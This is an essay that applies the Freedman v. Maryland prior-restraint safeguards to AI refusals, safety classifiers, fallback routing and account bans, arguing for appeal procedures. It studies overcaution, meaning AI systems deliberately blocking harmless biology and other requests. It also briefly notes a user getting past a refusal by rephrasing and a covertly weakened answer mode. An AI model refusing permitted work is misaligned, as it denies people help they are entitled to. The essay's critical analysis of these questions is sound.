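# Prior restraint safeguards as a model for appealing and overriding AI refusals

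## How AI systems refuse, and what prior restraint means

AI models decline some requests, and the companies that run them add separate controls that can stop a request even when the model would have answered it. In free speech law, a prior restraint is a rule or order that stops expression before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust prior restraints. Where they tolerated them, mainly in the boards that used to license films, they required procedural safeguards. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), set three requirements: the censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof, any interim ban must be brief, and the exhibitor must get a prompt decision from a judge. These Freedman safeguards could serve as a template for handling AI refusals, both for appeals, in which someone reviews a particular block and may reverse it, and for overrides,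 which let a blocked request proceed.

### One blocked request

On 9 June 2026, the day the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a person who asked the model to explain some lab results would probably have got the answer from a different model. Few biology questions are more harmless, but Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because building more precise safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

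A safety classifier first checked the lab results. This is a separate automated system that checks requests or outputs and can block them regardless of what the main model would have done. The classifier flagged the topic, and Fable 5 gave no answer. The question then went to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic described at the time as its next most capable model, and the user learned of the switch.

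Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* warned developers using its API, the interface by which other software calls the model, that they had to arrange the second model themselves. Developers who had not done so and sent the same question received a technically successful response with the word "refusal" in one field and no answer. On the same day, a small group of approved customers got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with classifiers removed. The model had the knowledge to answer, but the classifiers, which are separate software, blocked it.

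### Four places where a request can stop

Besides the classifier there are other controls, and the most familiar is the trained refusal, in which the model itself declines a request because it learned to in training. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes two steps that produce it. First, the model learns from example prompts paired with ideal answers written by people or other models. Then human or machine reviewers rank pairs of possible answers to the same prompt, and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer. If they prefer a polite refusal when a prompt is dangerous, the model learns to give one. The people whose preferences shape a refusal therefore expressed them long before the user typed anything, and the model applies them to a request that none of those people has seen.

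Users receive a refusal as ordinary prose, with a good reason, a vague one or none. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and gave a fuller reason only after further prompting. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised the material. El Touny attributes Copilot's refusal to its developer's policy, which seems right, but an outsider cannot tell whether the model's training or a filter around it produced the refusal. The wording of a request can also affect whether a system refuses. Another user told El Touny that ChatGPT had refused a question about the US government's AI Action Plan on safety grounds and then answered a rephrased version.

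People decide what a safety classifier should block by writing rules in advance, and no person reviews the individual case. Anthropic's staff write rules that separate safeguarded from permitted content, produce training data from them and train a smaller AI system on that data. The check runs on every request and covers everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. The design varies by model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cybersecurity check on Claude Opus 5 has two stages: a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and anything the probe flags goes to a second model, which judges the input and the output.

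Developers can usually find out which control stopped them. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals reach the developer under the same code, and that only a separate field names the classifier responsible. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now lists five values for that field: cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for everything else. Both the field and the explanation beside it can be empty. Since at least September 2026, Anthropic has charged developers for refusals in three of the five categories when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards.

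The third control, fallback, sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic decides in advance which model receives which topic. For the current Fable models, including Fable 5.2, biology requests go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning aren't sent to another model. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message or send it to the weaker model themselves. Users can return to Fable, but this may not last because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

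Testing firms have not settled whether a fallback counts as a refusal. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, blended the two models' answers into one score. The weaker model's answer may be good enough for somebody asking about lab results but not for somebody designing a drug. Anthropic does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research.

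Account suspension is different because it stops a person and every request that person might have made. It usually follows a pattern of conduct. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists retrospective analysis of misuse as a layer of its defences, alongside training and classifiers. Anthropic may ban a user for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms of service or creating an account in a country it does not serve. A banned user can still log in to submit an appeal form or export data.

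OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a mixture of automated detection and human review, after which the company "may" notify the user with reasons. OpenAI normally takes appeals through a link in the email that announces the ban. In *Account Deactivated*, an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that in July 2026 the login page showed only an error message, and that the email alleged policy violations without clearly explaining them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversed bans for the first half of 2026.

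### False positives and false negatives

All of these controls make mistakes. They block some harmless requests (false positives), like the one about lab results, and let through some harmful ones (false negatives). For a classifier of a given quality, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Anthropic chose to accept many false positives at launch and built in a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

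Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope set by its rules. Virology and toxicology are inside that scope, whoever is asking, because the wording of a request often cannot separate good uses from bad ones. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. So when a vaccine researcher with a legitimate question is blocked, the classifier is working as intended, and the researcher's appeal would have to challenge the rule or ask for an exception to it. Because Anthropic has narrowed the rule, an appeal over lab results need only show that the classifier misfired.

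### Prior restraint and why courts distrust it

The historical model for prior restraint is the licensing of printing presses. Printing helped rulers spread their authority faster, but it gave their opponents the same advantage. According to Annenberg Classroom, the English Crown licensed printers to contain that threat. First Amendment Watch's *Prior Restraint* traces the system to Henry VIII. Every press and printer needed a licence, and nobody could lawfully publish anything without prior approval from church or state authorities. The system expired in 1695, according to *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a Congressional Research Service text that the Congressional-Executive Commission on China republishes. The Crown could still prosecute printers for seditious libel after that, but only after publication.

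William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, used that difference to define liberty of the press. He wrote that it consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that a person who publishes something illegal must take the consequences (reprinted in Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*). The US Supreme Court took up the idea in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) and has since held that any system of prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against its validity. In a later case, quoted in FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment*, the Court called prior restraint "the most serious and the least tolerable infringement" on First Amendment rights. The presumption still leaves room for exceptions. In 1971 the government tried and failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, but at least five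 of the nine justices accepted that some prior restraints could be constitutional.

The distrust comes from how licensing works in practice. It is easy to impose, because a licenser only has to withhold a signature, while a prosecutor has to find the author, bring a charge and persuade a jury. It is also hard to see, since the public cannot judge the suppression of a text it has never read. Even if a court lifts a ban months later, the delay may already have ruined a story that depended on its timing. Licensers also err towards suppression. Schmidt, in *Prior Restraint and Censorship*, argues that the psychology of censors drives them to excess, that they have a stake in finding things to suppress, and that when they review everything before publication, they tend to ban what they are unsure about. Some legal scholars have argued since the 1940s that the doctrine is no longer useful, and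 the fear of a long prison sentence can indeed silence a writer about as well as a licenser can.

At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, and unlike in biology, users were not notified. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the only disclosure was a paragraph in a 319-page technical document. AI researchers objected loudly, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Anthropic had expected it to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. The affected users could not have appealed, because they would not have known their answers were restricted.

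Account suspension has features of both prior restraint and punishment, and its closest parallel is *Near*. A Minnesota court found that a newspaper had published scandalous and defamatory issues and forbade it to do so again. The dissenting justices saw no prior restraint, since no official had to approve each issue in advance. The majority thought this difference unimportant because the publisher would have had to clear future issues with the judge to avoid contempt. Suspension likewise responds to a user's past conduct, actual or alleged, by blocking requests the user has not yet written.

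The other three controls are more pre-emptive than earlier forms of censorship because they block an answer before any of its text exists. The English licenser had a manuscript and the film censor had a finished film, but a reviewer of an AI refusal would have only the request and would have to guess at the answer. The exception is a classifier that fires partway through an answer, when some of the text has already reached the user. Anthropic tells developers to treat that fragment as incomplete and discard it.

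The justices in *Freedman* were thinking of a state board that reviewed films. The First Amendment limits only government, and Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies, although a government sometimes causes a block. In June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for every user. Which parts of the courts' procedure could carry over to a trained refusal, a classifier's block, a fallback or a suspended account? The answer may differ between a refusal that a company chose, one that a government ordered or negotiated, and one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

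## The procedural rules courts imposed on censorship boards

### A film that would have passed

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, joined the distributor Times Film in testing Maryland's film censorship law. He showed *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution of 1916, without submitting it to the State Board of Censors. The film was unobjectionable, as the historian Laura Wittern-Keller writes in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)*, and Maryland conceded that the board would have licensed it. A state court still convicted Freedman, because showing any film without the board's approval was an offence.

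The law covered every film except newsreels. The board had to license films that were "moral and proper" and reject any that were obscene or that tended, in its judgment, to corrupt morals or incite crime, which included teaching the use of narcotics. The board had no deadline for deciding. If it rejected a film or ordered cuts, the exhibitor could ask for a second viewing by at least two members, then appeal to a city court in Baltimore, and then to the Maryland Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Nobody could lawfully show the film in the meantime.

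In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court found only one reported case that showed how long an appeal took. The first court ruling took four months and the film's final vindication took six. The justices also noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, and listed three. Three reversals are a poor measure of how often the board was wrong, since distributors presumably appealed only when they expected to win. But a distributor with a good case could lose months of showings before winning.

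Freedman argued that Maryland's procedure was likely to suppress lawful films along with unlawful ones. He did not argue that a state may never review a film before it is shown, a position the Court had rejected by a single vote in *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* (1961). The Maryland court had replied that someone who never applied for a licence could not complain about how the board handled applications. The Supreme Court disagreed. Even a person who could have obtained a licence simply by applying may challenge the licensing scheme, because the scheme as a whole threatens speech.

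### What each safeguard is for

Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, reasoned that because "the censor's business is to censor", a board may well be less responsive than a court to the interest in free expression. He thought many exhibitors would not go to court to correct a board's mistakes. A cinema's stake in any one picture might be too small to justify a long lawsuit, and the distributor could skip Maryland, since only four states and a handful of cities still had active censorship laws. A board's decision could therefore become final without a judge reviewing it.

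Brennan's first remedy was to reverse the burden. Under Maryland's law, the exhibitor had to start the lawsuit and then persuade the court that the film was protected speech. After *Freedman*, the board had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, so the board now lost the doubtful cases. It also had to issue the licence if it decided not to sue, whereas before 1965 a banned film stayed banned unless the exhibitor went to court.

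The limit on interim restraints (blocks that stay in force while under review) is meant to keep officials from using delay to impose a ban they could not justify. The board must either license the film or go to court "within a specified brief period". Any ban before the court's final decision may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that still lets a judge decide properly.

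The third requirement is a prompt final decision by a court. Brennan thought that putting a time limit on a temporary ban was not enough, because after the ban lapses, the board's refusal stays on record as an official opinion that the film is unlawful. An exhibitor who reads it may drop the film rather than risk prosecution. Only a judge who has heard both sides can make the final decision, because the Court considered no other procedure sensitive enough to free expression to support a permanent ban.

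The Court set no number of days. It offered as a model a New York procedure against obscene books, which it had upheld in *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957). A bookseller sued by the city was entitled to a trial within one day after the two sides had stated the points in dispute, and to a decision within two days of the trial's end. Brennan added that films might need different limits, since cinemas book them well ahead. An exhibitor could submit a film early enough for the whole case to finish before opening night.

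*Kingsley* is a slightly awkward model, partly because New York had no censor who reviewed books in advance. The city's lawyers sued over booklets titled *Nights of Horror* that had already been on sale for several weeks. The sellers agreed to a temporary ban and never used their right to a trial within a day, so the fastest timetable in this line of cases was approved without being tested. Brennan described the procedure in 1965 as postponing any restraint until a judge had ruled, but the statute allowed a temporary injunction before trial. Justice William O. Douglas had objected in 1957 that a judge could issue one without a hearing. New York's courts later prohibited that. Brennan had also dissented in *Kingsley*, because the statute gave booksellers no right to a jury.

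Douglas agreed in *Freedman* that the conviction had to be reversed, but he rejected the remedy. In a concurrence that Justice Hugo Black joined, he wrote that no form of censorship was permissible, "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be". He argued that government should not put a censor in a cinema because it could not put one in a publishing house or a pulpit. On this view, censorship boards are illegitimate, and better procedures make things worse if they help the boards survive.

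Later events give Douglas some support, though not much. Within two years, every state that still censored films except Maryland had stopped, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Maryland redrafted its law to meet the new requirements and went on censoring until 1981. So the safeguards were demanding enough that most states gave up, but a state willing to do the work could still run a licensing board.

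### How brief is brief?

Unlike Maryland's law, Chicago's film ordinance set a deadline for almost every step. The police superintendent had three days to have a film inspected and three more to decide. An exhibitor who was refused a permit had seven days to seek review. The appeal board then had fifteen days to watch the film, fifteen more to hold a hearing and five to announce its ruling. If it still refused a permit, it had to sue within ten days of the hearing. The process could take 50 to 57 days before the city went to court. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court held that this was too long.

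Chicago's procedure also failed at the judicial stage, because no rule required the trial judge to decide promptly. A local court rule promised a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer, but the trial judge in *Teitel* intended to get it changed, remarking that broken heads and fractured legs were far more important than "bleeding hearts". A deadline that binds only the censor is of limited use if the reviewing court can put other cases first.

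In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court set specific deadlines itself. Customs officers had seized 37 photographs from the luggage of Milton Luros, who was returning from Europe and planned to publish at least some of them in an edition of the *Kama Sutra*. The federal statute on obscene imports contained no time limits, so the Court read them in to keep the statute constitutional. The government had 14 days from the seizure to file suit, and the trial court had 60 days from the filing to decide. Delays that the owner caused did not count.

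The Court based these limits on earlier cases. In many of them, the government had sued within 14 days and the courts had finished within 60, so the limits would not cause officials undue hardship. In others, the government had taken up to six months to sue and the courts up to seven months to finish. The justices also thought importers could bear a 74-day delay because their business is slow anyway, but warned that a film censor's claim might call for different limits.

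The meaning of "brief" therefore depended on how fast judges could work and how much delay the speaker's business could tolerate. New York's timetable assumed that a court could try and decide an obscenity case within days, while the customs rule allowed about two and a half months. The Court did not try to estimate how much speech is lost per day of delay, which would be a more direct but much harder way to set a limit.

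Timing matters most for political speech. On 6 August 1966 the National States Rights Party, a white supremacist group, held a rally in Princess Anne, Maryland, and announced another for the next evening. Before it began, local officials obtained a court order banning rallies that would "tend to disturb and endanger" the county's citizens for ten days, and the second rally never took place. Maryland procedure would have given the organisers a hearing on two days' notice, but by then the date would have passed. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court set the ban aside, citing an earlier opinion that even a day or two of delay can be crucial in debates about public affairs.

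### A real court, and both sides in it

The main fault in *Carroll* was that the judge had heard only from the officials. They had not tried to notify the organisers, who were nearby and easy to find. Officers served some of them with the order at 6:10 that evening. The Court did not decide whether the rally was protected speech, and it left open the possibility that a judge could act without notice when the other side cannot be reached.

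The Court gave two reasons for insisting on a hearing. First, facts about a tense crowd are hard to establish and harder to evaluate, and officials who want a ban have a special interest in how they describe the danger. Second, a speaker who takes part can explain what would be lost and propose an alternative, which helps the court write a narrower order. The Court mentioned a judge in Alabama who had refused to rule on a proposed civil rights march until the other side could appear. The marchers submitted a detailed plan at the hearing, and the judge then protected the march as planned.

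The Post Office held a proper hearing of its own and still lost in court. Under a federal statute, the Postmaster General could cut off a seller of obscene material by returning customers' letters stamped "Unlawful" and refusing to pay their money orders. The department's Judicial Officer first held something close to a trial, with a full transcript, findings of fact and a reasoned opinion, followed by an internal appeal. In the case of the Mail Box, a magazine distributor, this took 61 days from complaint to order. The order took effect only once this process was over, so the procedure was in one respect less restrictive than Maryland's, which kept a film off the screen while the board decided.

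In *Blount v. Rizzi* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down the scheme because a distributor who lost still had to go to court and start over. Government lawyers pointed out that the Judicial Officer had many of the protections that keep judges independent. The Court answered that the Constitution requires the government itself to bring the case before a real court. The lawyers also offered to treat the order as having no effect once a distributor sued, but this did not solve the problem because the distributor would still have had to sue.

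The Postmaster General could also ask a judge to hold a seller's incoming mail during the internal case. The judge had to agree if there was "probable cause" to think the seller was breaking the law. The Court found this review too weak, even if it was quick, because a judge who finds probable cause has not decided whether the magazine is obscene. This seems to me a correct reading of *Freedman*, where the purpose of going to a judge was to get an independent answer to the question the censor had answered first.

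### Other venues, and speech nobody has seen yet

In October 1971 a promoter asked to stage the musical *Hair* for six days at a theatre that the city of Chattanooga leased. The board that ran the city's theatres refused. None of its members had seen the show or read the script, but they had heard that it contained nudity and obscenity, and concluded that it would not be "in the best interest of the community". They gave no written reasons. A federal judge held a hearing within days but considered only whether the promoter needed emergency relief. The promoter waited more than five months for a ruling on the board's objection and had to give up the original dates.

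In *Southeastern Promotions, Ltd. v. Conrad* (1975), the Supreme Court treated the refusal as a prior restraint that lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The Court doubted that any private theatre in Chattanooga would have suited the show, and said it would make no difference if one had. A restraint does not have to suppress a work completely. The Court cited an earlier case about a Dallas board that classified films as unsuitable for young people. Cinemas could still show those films, but they needed a special licence and had to advertise the classification, which was enough to make the scheme a prior restraint.

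Both points are relevant to AI refusals, because a blocked user can often try another company's model and a fallback gives a weaker answer instead of none. A government that ran the block would still have to provide the safeguards, even with these alternatives available.

*Hair* also resembles an AI answer because nobody could inspect it beforehand. The cast varied the show from city to city, and no actor was under contract to perform the nude scene. The Court used this to illustrate the dangers of prior restraint, because neither the board nor the lower courts could know exactly what would happen on stage.

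Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the outcome very odd. Whatever the board's errors, the parties had since had a trial, and two courts had found that the show would break Tennessee law. White asked whether Chattanooga was now supposed to license it anyway. The majority did not say whether *Hair* was obscene, and White had identified a real drawback of purely procedural rules, which is that a speaker can win without the Court deciding whether the speech was lawful. Douglas, by contrast, objected to officials screening content at all and called the safeguards "procedural band-aids".

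### Clear standards, and less procedure for neutral rules

A fair hearing does little good if the official may refuse for any reason. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor grant or deny annual permits for newspaper vending boxes on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for a denial and could attach any conditions that seemed "necessary and reasonable". The local newspaper, the *Plain Dealer*, sued without applying for a permit. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988).

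Brennan, again writing for the majority, saw two dangers in such open-ended power. A newspaper that must ask the mayor for a permit every year may go easy on the mayor, and no court can correct that because there is no decision to review. When the mayor does refuse a permit, a judge with no standard to apply can hardly tell a legitimate reason from a pretext. Requiring the mayor to give reasons did not solve this, since the mayor could simply write that a permit was not in the public interest. Fast judicial review did not solve it either, because the standards have to exist before the decision.

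White dissented here too, arguing that a city could probably ban the boxes altogether, and that the special rules for licensing should apply only where the Constitution protects the licensed activity itself. Brennan replied that a permit system, unlike a total ban, lets an official choose among newspapers.

Later cases require less of a government when it does not judge content. Dallas required licences for sexually oriented businesses, including adult bookshops and theatres. Six justices found the scheme invalid because it lacked adequate safeguards, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas*, but they disagreed about how many it needed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor required two: a licensing decision within a set and reasonable time, and the possibility of prompt judicial review. Under her opinion, the city did not have to go to court itself or carry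 the burden of proof there. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, according to the official report of the Supreme Court's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990). Brennan and two colleagues would have required all three safeguards.

O'Connor had two reasons for dropping the burden on the city. First, Dallas officials were checking applicants' general qualifications, not judging any book or film. Second, an applicant whose whole business depends on a licence has every incentive to sue, unlike a cinema with one film among many. The second reason applies whatever the content, and it suggests asking how much a blocked speaker stands to lose. A person with a single refused prompt usually has even less reason to go to court than Freedman's cinema did.

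The Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), holding unanimously that Chicago did not have to follow the *Freedman* procedure when it required permits for park events of more than fifty people. The challengers were campaigners for the legalisation of marijuana who had obtained some permits and been refused others. The permit rules applied to picnics as well as political rallies, and officials could refuse only on listed grounds, such as damage to the park or a clash with another event. The city still needed standards clear enough to guide its officials and to let a court review their decisions.

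Two years later, in *Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts*, the Court returned to adult businesses and held that prompt judicial review requires a prompt decision, not just an early chance to file papers. Colorado's ordinary court procedures were sufficient, provided judges used their existing powers to speed up cases in which delay threatened speech. The city's criteria were reasonably objective, such as whether the applicant was under age or had given false information.

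So the full set of safeguards applies when an official judges the content of speech, and fewer are needed when the official applies clear, content-neutral criteria. This fits Brennan's original worry, because an official who checks an applicant's age has little opportunity to over-censor, and a court can quickly spot a mistake. Under *Lakewood*, a rule with no criteria can't be treated as neutral, because it may hide a judgment about content.

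If a government ran AI controls, a classifier that blocks biology questions would need the full set of safeguards because it restricts speech based on content. A ban on accounts from a country the company does not serve would be closer to a content-neutral park permit.

### The theory, and some doubts about it

Much of this reasoning came from legal scholars. Brennan cited Thomas Emerson's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) for the point about the censor's incentives. Emerson compared how licensing and criminal prosecution work in practice. A licenser reviews everything, while a prosecutor picks a few cases, so licensing brings far more speech under official scrutiny.

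Henry Monaghan's *First Amendment "Due Process"* (1970) drew from the decisions the general principle that a court must hear both sides and decide whether speech is protected, either before the government restricts it or immediately afterwards. Monaghan later argued the *Hair* case for the promoter, and the Supreme Court cited the article in its decision.

In *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (1981), Vincent Blasi asked what licensing boards and court injunctions share that might justify special suspicion of both. Part of his answer was that both require someone to judge speech in the abstract, before it has had any effect on an audience. That argument seems strongest where the speech does not exist yet, as with *Hair* or a blocked prompt.

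Writing for the majority in *Kingsley*, Justice Felix Frankfurter doubted that the category of prior restraint deserved so much weight. He said the phrase was not "a self-wielding sword" and quoted the constitutional scholar Paul Freund, who wanted a pragmatic assessment of how each restraint operates. A criminal statute can frighten a bookseller at least as much as New York's civil procedure did, because the bookseller might learn that a book was illegal only on being prosecuted for it. New York's procedure gave the bookseller a warning and a quick hearing, with punishment only for disobeying a court order. Frankfurter compared the *Nights of Horror* sellers, who lost the right to sell particular booklets, with a California bookseller in a companion case, who was convicted of a crime and received a $500 fine, sixty days in jail and two years' probation.

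This is a good argument against treating the label as decisive, but a weaker one against the safeguards, because Frankfurter admired New York's procedure for its notice, speed and use of a judge, and *Freedman* later required much the same of film boards. The comparison also depends on New York having acted after the booklets were on sale, whereas Maryland's board blocked every film until the board approved it.

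The doctrine's historical basis is weaker than judges sometimes suggest. Bhagwat (2015), in *Posner, Blackstone, and Prior Restraints on Speech*, disputes the claim that the First Amendment originally banned only prior restraints. Blackstone was writing about the press, whereas "speech" in the 1790s meant talking to people in person. No government could license that in advance, so a free speech clause aimed only at prior restraints would have banned nothing. Bhagwat does not attack *Freedman*, and the case for its safeguards rests on how censors behave and the harm delay causes, not on Blackstone.

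| Safeguard | Danger it answers | Later limits |
|---|---|---|
| The censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof | A wrong ban stands because the speaker cannot afford to fight it | Three justices dropped it for adult-business licences in *FW/PBS*; it does not apply to neutral park permits (*Thomas*) |
| Any interim restraint must be brief and have a fixed end | Delay works as a ban that nobody has to justify | Customs officials get 14 days to sue (*Thirty-Seven Photographs*); other settings may need different limits |
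| A judge must decide promptly, after hearing both sides | Censors lean towards suppression, and even a lapsed ban deters speakers | Courts get 60 days in customs cases; ordinary court procedure is enough where licensing criteria are objective (*Littleton*) |

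## The case for giving AI users the same safeguards

Legal scholars applied the *Freedman* safeguards to automated blocking years before AI models became everyday tools. Dawn Nunziato wrote about government-imposed internet filters, Jack Balkin about governments that work through private companies, and Enrique Armijo about social media platforms. SpeechMap, a project that measures what AI models will and won't help people say, later extended the argument to those models.

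### Filters that nobody could appeal to a judge

By 2011, more than three dozen countries were filtering the internet, according to a count cited in *How (Not) to Censor* (Nunziato, 2011). Nunziato did not expect those countries to adopt American views about which speech deserves protection, but thought it more realistic to ask them to adopt American procedure. A country could keep its ban on Holocaust denial or pornography, but it would have to define the banned categories precisely, tell both the reader and the publisher that it had blocked a page and why, and let them appeal quickly to a court.

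Saudi Arabia told users about blocking more clearly than Britain did. A Saudi user who requested a banned site saw a page in Arabic and English saying that access was not allowed, and could fill in a form asking the authorities to unblock it. Most British internet providers blocked pages on a list kept by a private body, the Internet Watch Foundation, and returned the same "404" error as for a missing page, so users had no reason to think there was anything to appeal. In December 2008 the foundation listed Wikipedia pages that showed an album cover by the German rock band Scorpions, and thousands of people in Britain lost the ability to edit unrelated articles.

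Britain and Canada did offer appeals. In both countries, the organisation that kept the list reviewed its own decision, and then a police body made the final one. Nunziato thought this inadequate because no judge heard both sides.

Nunziato's most useful American precedent concerns child pornography, which almost no one defends. A Pennsylvania law let prosecutors get a court order, without the publisher present, requiring internet providers to block a site. Instead of seeking court orders, the state's attorney general sent providers informal notices giving them five days to comply. In 2004 a federal court held that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked procedural safeguards, even though prosecutors had probable cause to think the material illegal and the notices were nominally voluntary.

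### Digital prior restraint

In *Old School/New School Speech Regulation* (2014), Yale law professor Balkin described how governments increasingly target the companies that carry speech instead of the speakers. Many of these techniques have effects similar to a prior restraint, even without a licence or an injunction. In a law blog's extracts from the draft, *Regulated Speech* (2014), Balkin contrasts older methods, which need publicity because they frighten people into silence, with newer ones, which prevent the speech and work best when few people notice.

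Balkin (2017), in *言論規制*, the article's Japanese translation, lists six effects of prior restraint, most of which closely match the effects of AI controls. The first is deliberate overbreadth, which Balkin regards as a feature of filters meant to provide cheap and complete coverage. Anthropic's safety margin is deliberately overbroad in the same way.

Second, licensing shifts the burden of acting to the speaker. When the state does nothing, people go on speaking under a system of later punishment but stay silent under licensing. The harm from mistakes also shifts to the speaker, so the censor has little reason to avoid them.

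Balkin also warns that while a court asks whether speech is protected, an administrator asks only whether it fits a category on the list. The vaccine researcher blocked under Anthropic's biology rule has this problem.

Requiring permission also forces people to identify themselves, which makes them easier to find and punish. Verified access programmes require identification too, though a company checking a biologist's credentials is much milder than a king registering printers.

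Low visibility, also on Balkin's list, applies less well to AI refusals because most are obvious to the person refused. The hidden limits on Fable 5's answers about AI development were an exception that Anthropic quickly promised to end.

Balkin's example of a restraint without a deadline is Dajaz1, a hip-hop website. US immigration and customs officials relied on an inaccurate sworn statement to seize its domain name for allegedly helping people infringe copyright. The artists themselves had given the site the links in question. The government obtained repeated extensions in secret, without the site's owners present, and kept the site offline for a year. It then returned the domain name because it decided it lacked the grounds to go ahead.

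### From governments to platforms

Both scholars also proposed due process for private companies. A GW Law publication list includes a 2014 chapter by Nunziato proposing "digital due process" principles for technology companies. Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) argues that social media companies owe due process to users whose posts they block, especially when a government has pressed them to do it. Balkin starts from the Manila Principles, which civil society groups drew up in 2015. These call for public rules, and for an explanation and a hearing before a company removes anything. If that is impractical, the company should explain and review the decision as soon as possible afterwards.

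Newspapers never owed anyone a hearing over a rejected letter to the editor. But Balkin argues that newspapers mostly published their own work, whereas social media companies exist to publish what the public writes, and users depend on them for it. He doubts that the state could order companies to behave like good editors, but it could make due process a condition of their legal immunity for what users post.

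Enrique Armijo proposed a similar remedy in 2021, despite holding that a platform's moderation is itself protected speech. Armijo criticized AI that screens posts before anyone sees them, because it gives no advance notice and no reasons that an ordinary user could understand, and it inevitably blocks too much. Armijo concluded that users should get many of the notice and procedural rights that the First Amendment requires of governments. If moderation is protected speech, a government can't impose those rights on platforms, so platforms would mainly have to grant them voluntarily. The argument is easier to apply to AI companies because it doesn't depend on showing that a company is acting for the state.

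In *Automation in Moderation*, Bloch-Wehba (2020) argues that a company or government that accepts a high error rate has made a political decision, and that overblocking is therefore more than a temporary fault that better technology will fix. When YouTube removed videos supporting white supremacy in 2019, it also removed videos that documented and opposed white supremacy. Bloch-Wehba argues that the incentives to take down bad content always seem to outweigh the incentives to avoid such mistakes.

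### Text that never exists

SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* appeared after Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with safeguards that the US government had reviewed. Its author drafted it with help from Fable 5.

SpeechMap's main addition is that an AI refusal blocks speech earlier, while a person is still composing it. Balkin was writing about distribution, where a platform blocks or removes something a person has already written. The author of a blocked post can keep the draft, show it to a journalist or publish it elsewhere. After a refusal there may be no text at all, and nobody can count or read the essays that people would have written.

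This also makes errors harder to prove. Freedman could show *Revenge at Daybreak* to a judge, who could see that it was harmless, but a user whose request an AI refused has only the prompt to show. The developer could privately generate the missing answer for a reviewer to read, which would have been impossible with *Hair*. SpeechMap does not suggest this.

SpeechMap calls for disclosure but does not ask for an appeal body. It wants every refusal, in consumer apps as well as the API, to be labelled as a refusal, with a reason and the name of the model that answered. It also wants published refusal statistics by topic and model version, and a public record of what any government asked for and under what authority.

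### The argument in five premises

None of these authors proposes a *Freedman*-style procedure for the refusals of AI models. Combined, though, their arguments support one:

1. People have a strong interest in reading what an AI model can tell them and in writing with its help.
2. Controls that block an answer in advance share the main faults of prior restraint, because they catch too much and leave it to the blocked person to act.
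3. Refusing to help someone write or learn something burdens expression in much the same way as forbidding it.
4. Whoever runs the controls will tend to block too much, because users bear most of the cost of a wrong block.
5. Procedure can correct that tendency without requiring anyone to agree on which requests are dangerous.

Developers should therefore give blocked users some equivalent of the *Freedman* safeguards, whether or not the Constitution requires it.

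TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases legal protection for AI output on the reader's interest. It argues that the Supreme Court has often held that Americans may encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, so the effect on the reader matters more than where the text came from. This is its answer to critics who stress that no human is speaking. The constitutional right limits only government, but a reader has the same interest in the information when a company blocks it.

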